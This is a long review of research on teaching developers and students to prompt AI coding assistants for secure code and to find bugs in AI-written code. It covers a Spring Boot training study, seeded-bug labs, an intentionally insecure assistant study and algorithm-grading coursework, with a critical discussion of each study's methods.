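Six of the developers had up to five years of professional experience and six had more. They built the server-side code for a user-management system, covering registration, logins, password resets and uploaded documents. They wrote it in Java with Spring Boot, a widely used framework, and all used the same version of GPT-5.2 through the same web page. The requirements described features but not protections, which the developers had to think of themselves.

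Kharma and colleagues wrote two sets of requirements and adjusted them in a pilot until they took similar effort. Half of the developers implemented set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not look like an effect of the course. Both times, developers started from the same nearly empty project.

The course taught them to ask where a protection has to sit, and distinguished six layers:

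| Layer | Example of a weakness there |
|---|---|
| The programming language | A number overflows because Java arithmetic doesn't check its range |
| The standard library | An XML parser loads outside files because nobody switched that feature off |
| A third-party framework | The access rules in Spring Security leave a private page open |
| The operating system | A file changes between the moment the program checks it and the moment it opens it |
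| The compiler and runtime | A security check written as an `assert` does nothing because assertions are off in production |
| The application's own rules | Nothing stops a user from opening someone else's document |

Developers also learned to write structured requests. Each had to state what the code should do, which language and framework versions it would run on, how it should handle logins, permissions, input and errors, and which security assumptions applied at the relevant layers. For example, "add a password reset" might become a request for a reset link that works once, expires after 15 minutes and doesn't reveal whether an account exists. Kharma and colleagues timed the course but do not report how long it took.

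Two of the researchers then reviewed all 24 programs by hand. They worked independently from a written guide, recorded the type, severity and location of each weakness, and discussed their disagreements. They gave each program a score that counts severe weaknesses more heavily:

S = 4C + 3H + 2M + L

Here C, H, M and L are the numbers of critical, high, medium and low-severity weaknesses. The totals for all twelve developers were:

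Before: 4 × 24 + 3 × 80 + 2 × 38 + 20 = 432

After: 4 × 5 + 3 × 54 + 2 × 33 + 19 = 267

The score fell by 38%, and the number of weaknesses fell by 31.5%, from 162 to 111. Critical weaknesses dropped the most, from 24 to 5. After the course, the average program still had about nine weaknesses, five of them critical or high.

Nine of the twelve developers improved their score (lower is better), two stayed the same and one did worse. One of the nine improved by only a point, from 37 to 36, while three others account for 100 points of the 165-point drop in the total. The weaknesses can also change without changing the score. One developer scored 28 both times but went from nine weaknesses to fourteen, with three fewer critical ones, two more high-severity ones and six more low-severity ones.

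The p-value for the score is 0.0059. The test leaves out the two developers whose scores didn't change and ranks the other ten changes by size. Only one change was for the worse, and it was the second smallest. If scores on the second program were no better on average than on the first, each change would be as likely to go up as down, which gives 1,024 equally likely patterns. Six of these are at least as lopsided as the real one, and 6 ÷ 1,024 is 0.0059. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but the calculation doesn't show whether the course caused it.

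Some kinds of weakness hardly changed:

| Kind of weakness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, passwords and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Access to data or functions | 30 | 14 |
| Logging and error messages | 28 | 20 |
| Secrets and encryption | 16 | 15 |
| Protection against abuse and overload | 13 | 15 |
| Debugging features and configuration | 12 | 8 |
| Sessions and browser protections | 8 | 8 |
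| Input checks and links to other systems | 6 | 4 |
| File handling | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows account for 37 of the 51 weaknesses that disappeared, and the course had emphasised these topics. That isn't encouraging for transfer to other topics, although the numbers in the lower rows are too small to conclude much from.

### Other explanations for the improvement

All twelve developers worked without training first, and no comparison group built two programs without taking the course. By the second program, the developers had already built a similar backend with the same model, and they could draw on that experience even though they started from a clean project. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also did much better in their second round, after only practice and feedback on their results.

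Kharma and colleagues argue that practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the gains were large and most developers improved. The size of the gains is a reasonable argument, but practice would also tend to help most people. The researchers call the study quasi-experimental and don't claim to have proved that the course caused the improvement.

The course may also have worked mainly as a reminder, like the security instructions in Braz and colleagues' experiment. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gives some reason to think a reminder wouldn't have been enough. The 44 professional developers in that study knew the researchers would evaluate the security of their code, but only a few explicitly considered security when they used GitHub Copilot, and none wrote a fully secure solution.

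The people who counted the weaknesses also designed the study, and they don't report whether they knew which programs were written after the course. If they knew, they may have unintentionally judged those programs more leniently. This matters most for the severity ratings, because rating severity takes more judgment than deciding whether a weakness exists. The drop in the number of weaknesses, regardless of severity, is still statistically significant (p = 0.037), so the result doesn't depend entirely on those ratings.

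A program can also have fewer weaknesses because it has fewer features. Kharma and colleagues used automatic tests only to confirm that they could evaluate each program, and they don't report how many features each developer finished. A developer who spent the second session on security might have left out a feature, along with any weaknesses it would have had.

### Learning to prompt and learning to detect

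Suppose two developers need the shipping function. One tells the model that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free, and gets correct code with `>=`. The other makes a vaguer request, gets code with `>`, then notices the mistake and fixes it. Both hand in the same function, but only the second developer detected a mistake.

Kharma and colleagues' totals can't show whether the developers got better at detecting weaknesses or at writing requests. If the model originally wrote 200 weaknesses into the twelve programs, the developers removed 38 of them, or 19%, to leave the 162 that the reviewers counted. After the course, 111 remained. The developers might have become better at detection and removed 89 out of 200. Or they might still have removed only 19%, but written better requests, so that the model produced just 137 weaknesses.

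The second explanation seems more likely, because the course taught developers what to put in a request. Better requests can produce a gain of about this size even when nobody reviews the code. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build web applications from 100 specifications. Each agent built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as strong password hashing, secure cookies and checks that users could act only on their own data. Across the 400 applications, security scanners reported about 35% fewer problems when the request included the paragraph.

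That figure is close to the 31.5% in the training study, but partly by coincidence. A scanner's warning is weaker evidence than a weakness that two people confirmed, and most of the warnings that disappeared concerned simple settings. Still, a developer who learned only to paste in such a paragraph might have looked like a successful trainee.

Andročec's experiment also bears on why some weaknesses survived the course. Kharma and colleagues suggest that session and browser protections depend more on a framework's default settings than on how developers write requests. But cookie settings and browser security headers were among the things that Andročec's paragraph improved most. The simpler explanation is that the course didn't stress these protections, so developers didn't ask for them. (The two studies used different frameworks, so this is only a guess.)

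The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications declared. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. A developer who relies on better requests may therefore also have to review the packages, which few people read.

Security requests seem to help more when they are concrete. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (2026), by Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues, tested the prompting method behind the course on three models, without developers. Prompts that only described the task led to 92 security findings across 200 tasks in three programming languages. Adding a general instruction to write secure code led to 100. Specific advice on how to prevent the weaknesses relevant to each task reduced the number to 39.

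In Java, the language of the training study, findings fell from 27 to 4, but 19 of the 23 that disappeared came from a single Claude model. GPT-5 had two findings with either kind of request. Because it had so little to improve on these small tasks, better requests might still help it on a whole backend. But the method's success on Java may not extend to the developers in the training study, who used a later version of GPT-5.

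Experiments with older models found smaller effects or none. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant reduction in vulnerabilities from any prompting method it tested, including one that named likely weaknesses. In *Broken by Default* (2026), explicit security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Better prompting is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the trained developers' improvement.

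Developers can probably learn to write better requests quickly. In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 developers at the consulting company Accenture an hour with an AI tutor that asked about what their requests had left out. It might ask what a function should do with an empty list. The developers wrote requests for three programming tasks beforehand and for three new ones afterwards, without the tutor. Their average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100. They improved most at stating constraints and saying how the code should handle errors, but the clarity of their requests didn't change.

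This study also had no comparison group, and everyone got the same three tasks first, so good requests may have been easier to write for the later tasks. The scores came from the same model and criteria that the tutor used, so some of the gain may reflect learning what scores well with that model. Mehra and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the resulting code or ask anyone to review it. A developer who has learned to ask about empty lists might also check for them in finished code, but nobody has tested this.

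An employer who only wants safer software may not care which skill produced it, but the difference matters when a model ignores a clear request. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study often failed to meet requirements that the specification stated outright, and only a reviewer or a better test can catch that. Reviewers may also notice unexpected problems in the code, whereas a request can only mention problems the developer foresaw.

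A good course could teach developers both to specify protections and to review code for them, since a developer who knows that a program must check who owns a document can ask for that check and also look for it. Interviews and observed sessions with 15 professional engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggested that developers who use AI assistants now tend to think about security during review instead of while writing code. If so, teaching them to specify protections would move some of that thinking back to the start, but they would still need review to catch whatever they forgot.

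Kharma and colleagues plan to analyse the logs of what developers asked the model. If the logs also contain the model's answers, the researchers could count the weaknesses in each answer and see how many the developer removed before handing in the program.

### A platform for finding and fixing vulnerabilities

Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, in *Enabling Secure Coding*, describe training that involves more actual review. They built a website called the AI Secure Coding platform and tried it out at a three-day workshop for industry developers in March 2025. At the end of the second day, after the lessons on secure coding, participants could work through three pieces of vulnerable code in four steps:

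1. Find the vulnerabilities without help and mark them with comments.
2. Ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini about the code and the comments.
3. Revise the comments.
4. Fix the code and submit it.

The order is sensible because developers have to commit to an answer before they see any advice, so they can't simply agree with the chatbot. They can then compare its answer with their own. Some classes for students use similar exercises.

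Eighteen developers, most with more than ten years of experience, tried the platform and answered a survey. Twelve agreed that language models improve vulnerability detection, and eleven agreed that model-assisted reviews reduce human error. Half chose "trust but verify" to describe their attitude. These answers are good evidence that the participants liked the idea of AI-assisted review, but people who volunteer for an exercise at a security workshop may be keener than their colleagues.

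The survey can't establish that anyone became better at finding vulnerabilities. Amburi and colleagues conclude that AI help can reduce errors and uncover more defects, but they don't report how many vulnerabilities participants found at any step. Nobody took a test before the workshop, and there was no comparison group. All the code was vulnerable, so the exercise couldn't have measured false alarms on correct code. Amburi and colleagues also treat experienced developers' faster reviews as a sign of efficiency, which is hard to judge without knowing what those reviews missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, successful reviews took longer than unsuccessful ones.

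Participants' conversations with the chatbot are more revealing than their survey answers. After removing duplicates and submissions without a usable conversation, the researchers had 28 submissions from 13 people. Most of these conversations began with a request such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?" The chatbot had no list of correct answers, so it could only produce another assessment. Developers who say they trust but verify may therefore be leaving the verification to the model too. But we can't tell how common this was among all participants, because the selection left out people who never used the chatbot.

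The platform saved the comments, so the researchers could still count how many vulnerabilities people found before and after the chatbot's advice. That comparison would measure how useful the chatbot is as a review aid. To measure what the workshop taught, they would have to have participants do the first step on the opening morning and again at the end, with different code.

### Other workplace training

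The other available examples offer even less evidence about detection. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how AI assistance affects code maintainability, cites two in its review of earlier work. IBM surveyed 669 people from a training programme for its own coding assistant about their attitudes and productivity. In the other study, developers had two weeks of training with GitHub Copilot, and the researchers reported fewer bugs and fewer signs of poor design in the code.

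No published randomised trial appears to have trained professional developers to review AI-written code and then measured how many mistakes they found. The older experiments on code inspection don't provide that evidence either. Companies may have unpublished results from their own courses.

Such a trial could be fairly small. Suppose a course raises d′ by 0.5, like the imaginary course B, and each developer reviews 100 changes in the final test. If the standard deviation of developers' true sensitivity is about 0.5, which is a guess, a trial with 23 trained and 23 untrained developers would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. But at five minutes per change, each developer would spend more than eight hours on the test. The time required may be one reason employers prefer surveys.

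## Classes that give students deliberately faulty AI code

Universities can run much larger studies than most workplaces, because hundreds of students do the same exercises in the same week. Several teachers have used AI-written code with mistakes as practice material. Good models usually solve beginners' exercises correctly, so the teacher adds mistakes on purpose or asks the model to add them in a second request.

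### A lab with a bug in nearly every answer

For *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. A session was one student's work on one task. The students had a week to complete a graded take-home lab with five tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in an array, and needed to solve two of them for credit. They described each function in plain English to an assistant based on GPT-4o mini, a small model, which then wrote the code. But the code went through several steps before the student saw it:

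1. The system ran the model's code on hidden tests.
2. If the code failed, the student got it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug. It often came from a prompt that described the task wrongly or incompletely.
3. If the code passed, the system asked the same model for five versions with a realistic bug.
4. The system ran these versions on the tests too, and the student got the first one that compiled but failed.
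5. If none of the five qualified, the student got the original, correct code. This happened in about 7% of cases.

The check in step 4 matters because a model told to add a bug may make a harmless change instead, and the student would then search for a mistake that isn't there. When a better prompt produced correct code, the system usually added a new bug, so most students had to edit the code themselves to finish a task.

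One task was to find the position of the last zero in an array. With one of the most common seeded bugs, the function might look like this:

```c
int last_zero(int a[], int size) {
    for (int i = size; i >= 0; i--) {
        if (a[i] == 0) return i;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

C numbers array positions from 0, so an array of five numbers has positions 0 to 4. The loop should start at `size - 1`, which is position 4, but it starts at position 5, just past the end of the array. C doesn't check for this, so the program usually reads whatever is next in memory. If that is zero, the function wrongly returns 5. Otherwise the loop moves on and may well give the right answer. Like the mistake in the shipping function, this is an error at a boundary, and a reader can find it by working out what the loop does on its first pass.

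The table shows how students responded when the first code they received for a task had a bug:

| | After a seeded bug | After a natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.57% | 45.42% |
| Wrote a new prompt first | 31.46% | 51.71% |
| Immediate success, all responses | 89.92% | 51.16% |
| Immediate success after editing | 92.22% | 63.33% |
| Immediate success after a new prompt | 87.74% | 43.30% |
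| Typical (median) size of an edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

Students edited the code more often after a seeded bug than after a natural one, and they succeeded more often, mostly because of how the lab worked. A seeded bug was always a small change to a correct program, whereas a natural bug could mean the student had misunderstood the task. Students who got a seeded bug had also just written a prompt good enough to produce correct code, so they may have been stronger on average. The tasks differed too, with natural bugs appearing in 93% of first answers to the hardest task, adding binary numbers, but in only a third of first answers to the task of counting negative numbers. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a measure of which kind of bug is harder.

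The 89.92% also includes successes that involved no repair. When a student wrote a new prompt, the researchers counted a success if the model's next code passed the tests before the system put another bug in it. Unsurprisingly, the code usually passed, since the model had just solved the same task. Multiplying the share of students who edited the code by their success rate gives a better estimate of how many repaired it. Students fixed about 62% of the first seeded bugs by hand before trying another prompt, compared with about 29% of the first natural bugs.

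In a survey after the lab, about 52% of students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-written code. The researchers also sorted 204 written answers by theme, and the most common was practice in understanding and debugging code. One student compared the exercise to chess puzzles, which help players find tactics in real games. Another had decided to try writing code alone first and to use only AI code they understood. The students seem to have found the lab worthwhile, although the researchers asked them only about its benefits, which invited favourable answers.

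### Repairing a bug someone else has found

The lab doesn't measure whether students can detect bugs, because they could see that a hidden test had failed and only had to find out where the code was wrong. They had also been told at the start that the model was likely to make mistakes and that they should read its code carefully. They never had to decide whether a program was correct, so the lab has no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

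The Auckland students knew that a bug existed, which probably made their task much easier. A reviewer who doesn't know this has more to do. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects they were given, but the tasks and the people were different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the Auckland one.

Finding the cause of a failed test is still a useful skill, and practising it might help people notice similar bugs later. The study can't show whether it helped, because no comparison group did the lab without seeded bugs, and nobody took a test before the lab or some time after it. Pădurean and colleagues suggest adding both in future work.

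Their system would need few changes to measure detection, since it already has a correct and a faulty version of many programs. It could show one of the two at random, hide the test results, and ask the student to approve or reject the code before revealing the answer. To measure what the lab taught, instructors could give half of the class a version without seeded bugs, then have everyone judge programs for new tasks. With 450 students in each group and ten correct and ten faulty programs per student, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain in d′ of about 0.15. This assumes, as before, that people's true sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.5. A trial in a large university course could detect much smaller effects than one at a company with a few dozen developers.

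*BugSpotter* (2024), an earlier system that used a language model to make faulty programs, came a little closer to detection. Students in an introductory course wrote test cases to expose the bug in a program, so they had to find a revealing input themselves, as a reviewer must with a silent defect. But the exercise was explicitly about debugging, so they had no reason to doubt that there was a bug. The researchers randomly gave each student one of ten exercises, five with bugs from a model and five with bugs from an instructor. That makes it possible to compare the two sources of exercises, but not trained students with untrained ones.

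### Insecure code without a warning

*Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students notice a flaw without being told to look. The participants were 61 undergraduates in a security class. All had used AI programming tools, and 51 had already completed a security course. In a set-up the researchers call Bifröst, the students did two short Python tasks in a common code editor, with an assistant configured to give insecure code. The students didn't know this, and the task descriptions didn't mention security.

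The first task was to encrypt and decrypt text. The assistant suggested ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of encrypted text, so patterns in the original remain visible. The second task was to run Linux commands from Python, and the assistant suggested the setting `shell=True`, which can let an outsider who controls part of the input run their own commands. The code worked in both cases, so both flaws were silent defects.

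Of the 61 students, 58 submitted insecure code for the first task and 60 for the second. Before the tasks, 31 said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption.

Park and colleagues conclude that students had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. That may be true, and it would fit Braz and colleagues' results. But students who have taken a security course may not remember why ECB is unsafe. To separate inattention from ignorance, Park and colleagues could have told some of the students to check for security flaws.

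Only one student corrected the assistant's insecure suggestions, in both tasks. The other two who submitted secure encryption had asked for a secure mode in their prompts, so they had no flaw to detect. All three had said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, and Park and colleagues suggest that scepticism may be a useful first step. The evidence for this is weak, because even if scepticism made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three came from the sceptical half of the class.

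Afterwards, the researchers emailed each student a report that explained the flaws in their code and revealed that the assistant had been unsafe by design. The report linked to an optional survey, and the researchers could match 21 students' answers with the ones they had given before the tasks:

| Attitude to the security of AI-written code | Before the tasks | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted it | 4 | 2 |
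| Neither trusted nor distrusted it | 7 | 4 |
| Distrusted it | 10 | 15 |

The shift towards distrust was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.033), which looks only for a change in that direction. The number of students who gave no particular security reason for their answer fell from eight to three, and the number who mentioned insecure code rose from seven to ten.

These are all changes in attitude. The students didn't write or review any more code after reading the report, so the study can't show that they got better at finding flaws. An early version of *Supporting Students in Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code* (Park, Lim and colleagues) claimed that most participants had acquired the skills to recognise insecure AI-generated code. The newer version drops this claim and says the effect on behaviour is untested.

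Even the change in attitude is hard to interpret. The comparison leaves out two thirds of the class, and the students who answered had just read about their own mistakes and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear. The study also had no comparison group, and students' trust can fall without any training. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that more students reported a drop in trust after extended use of a coding assistant than after first using it.

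It isn't clear that more distrust was the right lesson either. The survey asked about AI tools in general, but the students had seen an assistant that was built to fail, which is little evidence of how often an ordinary assistant writes insecure code. Their trust may therefore have become less well calibrated. Two of the 21 students became more trusting. One said they hadn't come across any dangerous code, and the researchers suspect this student either hadn't read the report properly or didn't believe it.

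### Smaller classroom studies

*Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (Frazier and Damevski, 2026), a randomised study, tested whether students learn more from flaws in their own code. After 71 students handed in their final projects, some saw their own project with a security flaw inserted by a model, and the others saw a textbook example of the same kind of flaw. An instructor checked the altered projects first because some of the inserted flaws were unclear or seemed forced.

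The two groups rated their ability to recognise and fix such flaws about equally. Students who saw their own code reported less confusion, but this was the only significant difference among twelve questions, so it could easily be due to chance. Both groups studied flawed code, so the comparison couldn't show whether flawed code is worth using. The study also relied entirely on students' self-reports. If the students had reviewed a few unfamiliar programs at the end, the random assignment would have made this a good test of whether familiar code makes better practice material.

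Sakibayev, Sakibayeva and Toybazarov (2026), in *AI-Generated Errors as a Learning Tool*, report a larger effect from a C++ club at Zhetysu University in Kazakhstan. Over a series of meetings, 40 students found and corrected deliberate errors in code from ChatGPT. The club's 40 members from the year before had explained, improved or extended ChatGPT's code instead. Each year's members formed two subgroups of 20, and their average exam marks out of ten were:

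| | First subgroup | Second subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on code with deliberate errors | 7.78 | 9.25 |
| Practised on code without deliberate errors | 6.23 | 7.25 |

These students did have to find errors in an exam, which tests detection more directly than a survey does. But only the group that had practised on faulty code got an exam with deliberate errors. The others had to improve or extend working code, so the difference in marks may simply mean that their exam was harder. The two subgroups that practised on faulty code also differed by almost 1.5 points despite getting the same lessons, nearly as much as the difference the researchers attribute to the method. The statistical tests compared average marks on ten topics, which ignores how much individual students varied.

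Some of the errors were missing brackets and semicolons. Finding these may help students learn C++, but it is poor practice for reviewing AI-written code, because current models rarely make such errors and a compiler catches them.

A course can also use a model's mistakes to teach the subject itself. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes*, Hosseini (2026) describes a database course in which 13 students criticised and revised faulty AI-written designs every week. Their average score on seven questions about databases rose from 4.25 to 6.83. The study had no comparison group, so the increase may reflect what students usually learn in a database course. It also did not test whether students could find errors.

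### The case for seeded bugs

If a model always gives students correct code, they get no practice in finding mistakes, and they may learn that checking is a waste of time. Adding bugs on purpose solves this problem. Because the teacher knows exactly where the bug is, they can also tell students at once whether they found it.

In Auckland, though, almost half of the first answers (48%) had a natural bug, partly because the model was small and partly because the students' prompts were poor. Students often fixed these bugs by correcting their description of the function's name and inputs. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but it still couldn't reliably infer what a student had left out. Natural bugs therefore mostly taught students to write better requests, while seeded bugs gave them faulty code for correct requests, which is what a reviewer faces when an agent gets a clear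 instruction wrong. As models improve, such cases will become harder to find in beginners' exercises without seeding.

### Artificial bugs

Seeded bugs may be too unlike real ones. The Auckland system usually made one small change to a correct program. One bug made the program count every negative number twice, and another reversed the comparison in a sorting function. Tufano and colleagues' catalogue of real problems includes many cases where the model left out part of the request, and a misread requirement can affect a whole program. Someone who has learned to look for a wrong symbol won't necessarily notice that a feature is missing.

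This problem comes more from the choice of bugs than from seeding them. A system could delete the code for one requirement, or ask a model to solve a slightly different problem, and then use the same tests to confirm that the result is wrong. To find out whether this gives better practice, researchers would have to test students afterwards on mistakes that models made without being prompted to.

Teachers could also describe the situations in which a model tends to go wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted the items in two datasets into groups and found groups where a model often failed. Earlier attempts to teach people such patterns had not fully succeeded in reducing over-reliance. Stringham and colleagues think this is partly because the methods for finding the patterns were poor, and they propose testing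 whether people can use the patterns to predict when a model is likely to be wrong.

Their work isn't about code, but the idea could help a reviewer decide which changes deserve the most time. The reviewer would still have to find the mistake, and the patterns might differ in the next model.

### Distrust and the expectation of a bug

A class that uses only faulty code may teach students to reject everything, and the teacher wouldn't notice. Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWars*, show why it helps to include correct code. They asked 18 students at Cardiff University to look for security weaknesses in three programs without saying who had written them. The students then rated each program from 1 (no errors) to 5 (a lot of errors):

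| Program | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Written by a student, with weaknesses | 3.33 |
| Written by an AI model, with weaknesses | 2.43 |
| Written by an expert as a secure control | 2.66 |

The secure program got a slightly worse rating than the flawed AI-written one, and students reported serious problems in it, such as passwords or keys written directly into the code. With so few students, the small difference in ratings could be chance, but nothing suggests that they could tell the two programs apart. They hadn't taken a course with seeded bugs, so that method didn't cause these false alarms. Being asked to look for weaknesses may have been enough to cause them. If Chaudhary and colleagues had used only flawed programs, many of the same complaints might have passed for successful detection.

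Students may also come to expect a bug every time. In the Auckland lab, more than 90% of the programs students received were faulty, compared with about 5% in Cuadron and Gupta's tests of single requests. People who search for rare targets become less willing to report them, so students who leave the class ready to flag almost anything might flag too little after a few months of mostly correct code.

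*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) recommends giving students a mixture of AI-written code that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or reasonable elsewhere but unsuited to the project. Students would then have to decide each time whether there is a problem, and the teacher could count false alarms. The recommendation comes from a literature review, not from an experiment comparing different mixtures.

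With a realistic mixture in which, say, 5% of the programs were faulty, a student would have to review 400 programs to encounter 20 bugs, which would take more than 33 hours at five minutes each. If half were faulty, 40 programs and a little over three hours would be enough. A teacher could use the half-and-half mixture for most of the practice and then give a longer series with few bugs, so that students also experience reviewing code that is nearly all correct.

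## Coursework in grading AI solutions, debugging and testing

If exercises are hard enough for a model to get wrong, teachers don't have to add bugs to its work. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) used such exercises in an algorithms course at Purdue University. They gave ChatGPT-4o each problem several times beforehand and kept the ones for which its solutions were consistently wrong or incomplete.

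### Grading a solution instead of writing one

The course had six homework assignments, each with three ordinary exercises and a very hard one. On the first three assignments, about half of the 220 students solved the hard exercise themselves, while the others asked ChatGPT to solve it and graded the answer. The halves swapped roles for the last three. Students who usually worked together were randomly assigned to a half as a group.

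Graders had to say whether the algorithm and its proof were correct, point out any mistake, and argue that it was either minor (such as an arithmetic error) or major (such as a missing step). They didn't have to write a correct solution.

One problem asked for the longest amusement ride that someone could build from spare parts. Each part is a string of pluses and minuses, where a plus climbs one foot and a minus drops one. The ride has to start and end on the ground and can never go below it. Here is a small example:

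- `--+++`
- `++`
- `---`

All three parts fit if the ride starts with `++`, continues with `--+++` and ends with `---`. It climbs to 2 feet, dips to the ground, climbs to 3 feet and comes back down, for a total length of 10. But a program that tries the parts in the order listed skips the first one, because it would start by going underground. It then takes `++`, but adding `---` would end the ride a foot below the ground, so it reports that no ride is possible. The intended solution therefore first sorts the parts by how low each one goes, with a slightly different order for parts that end lower than they start. ChatGPT's solution left out the sorting.

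ChatGPT's code also often stored too little information. The intended method, dynamic programming, solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. This table needs two dimensions, one for the parts considered so far and one for the height of the track. With the parts `+`, `++` and `-`, for example, the longest track after the first two parts is `+++`, but the remaining part can't bring it back to the ground. The correct ride is `+-`, which a program can find only if it also kept the shorter track that ends at 1 foot. ChatGPT often used a one-dimensional table. If that table has only one entry per part, it keeps the longest track and loses the one that works.

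Like the mistake with the order of exactly 50 euros, these flaws show up only on some inputs. A grader who tried a few parts that already happened to be in a workable order would see the right answer.

The average scores for the hard exercises, out of ten, were:

| Topic | Students who graded | Students who solved |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.41 | 6.23 |
| Divide and conquer | 6.38 | 5.95 |
| Dynamic programming (the ride) | 6.11 | 5.36 |
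| Graphs | 6.41 | 2.99 |
| Network flow | 7.21 | 3.90 |
| Reductions | 6.54 | 5.55 |

Students scored higher when they graded AI solutions than when they solved problems themselves, but nearly all of the advantage came from the last three topics. One half of the class scored 18 percentage points higher when grading and the other half 9 points higher, an average advantage of 13.5 points. This average is about eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though students who worked together probably had similar scores. The significance test that Dickey and colleagues report (p = 0.035) compares the 18 with the 9 rather than testing the average advantage, and the gap between those two figures mainly reflects the harder problems later in the course.

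The advantage is harder to interpret because the two tasks had different marking criteria. Solvers needed a correct algorithm, a proof and an analysis of its running time, while graders got credit for identifying and explaining the mistakes. Finding a flaw in a hard solution may be easier than producing a good one. The homework also can't measure how well students tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, because Dickey and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT would get wrong.

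On the exams, which were the same for everyone, grading made no significant difference:

| | Had graded the preceding hard exercises | Had solved them |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm (out of 101) | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Related midterm question (out of 15) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Final exam (out of 113) | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Related final question (out of 15) | 5.43 | 5.79 |

Each related question needed the same main idea as one of the hard exercises. The midterm question was about choosing trading strategies without making suspiciously large profits. Like the ride problem, it required students to sort the input and fill in a table. It was so difficult that at least half of each group scored zero, so it could hardly have revealed a difference between the groups (a floor effect). The final exam question is more informative, but its result is still compatible with any effect of grading from a loss of about 1.7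 points to a gain of about 1.0.

The exam totals were unlikely to differ much, because the hard exercise was worth only 10 of the 100 points on each assignment and everyone solved the other three exercises. Dickey and colleagues conclude that teachers can include some grading without a broad loss in performance, but they don't claim that grading and solving are equally good.

The bigger limitation for code review is that the exams tested problem-solving, not finding mistakes. Students may have become better at spotting flawed algorithms without getting higher marks. The midterm would have been the ideal time to check, because half of the class had graded three AI solutions and the other half none. Dickey and colleagues could have added a few correct and flawed solutions for everyone to judge. By the final exam, everyone had graded three, so this comparison was no longer possible.

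Students gave the exercise a median helpfulness rating of 3 out of 5, and 77% said it hadn't changed how they studied for exams. Those who had changed their habits found it more helpful, though they may have been keener students to begin with. Dickey and colleagues suggest asking graders to do more, such as finding an input on which the algorithm fails or proposing a correction.

Lecturers can also grade an AI solution together with the class. Overklift and Zaidman (2026), in *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course*, describe doing this in a course of about 500 students at Delft University of Technology. ChatGPT's answer to an old exam looked good at first, but when the class went through it with the lecturers' marking scheme, it earned only about 6.7 out of 10. Among other things, ChatGPT had incorrectly converted a formula from the assignment into code.

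In an earlier lecture, ChatGPT wrote a method that checks whether two `Person` objects are equal. If a programmer later adds a `Student` type with a similar method, a person can equal a student with the same name and age even though the student doesn't equal the person. The code compiles without a warning, so this is a good example of a silent defect. Overklift and Zaidman report that some of the mistakes surprised students, but they didn't measure whether anyone learned to find such mistakes without a lecturer.

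### Why studying mistakes might help

Outside programming, researchers have studied erroneous examples, which are worked solutions that contain a mistake. Dickey and colleagues cite experiments on decimals and algebra in which erroneous examples improved students' understanding. These examples usually appeared alongside correct ones and worked especially well when students had to explain the important features.

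Explaining the mistake seems to matter a lot. *ExplainRoute* (2026), a paper on programming tutors, reviews research on self-explanation and concludes that people gain understanding by putting an explanation into words, not merely by reading a correct one. A student who writes "the table is wrong" under ChatGPT's ride solution may be guessing, but to explain why it is wrong, the student has to work out which track the program would lose.

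*Why and How to Implement Worked Examples in Upper Division Theoretical Physics* (2023) cites evidence that explaining why a solution is wrong helps learners avoid the same error later, but adds that finding and explaining errors helps only learners who already know enough about the subject. This seriously limits the approach for beginners like those who couldn't trace Code Llama's programs, because they would have to explain a mistake in code they can't follow.

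The evidence from software courses is more limited. *Example-Based Learning in Software Engineering Education* (2025), a survey of teaching studies, found seven that used erroneous examples. In one, students looked for errors in each other's diagrams of a program's structure and later made fewer errors of their own. In another, which taught Python, intentional errors did not hinder learning. This is reassuring for teachers who worry about confusing their students, but it doesn't show that the errors helped.

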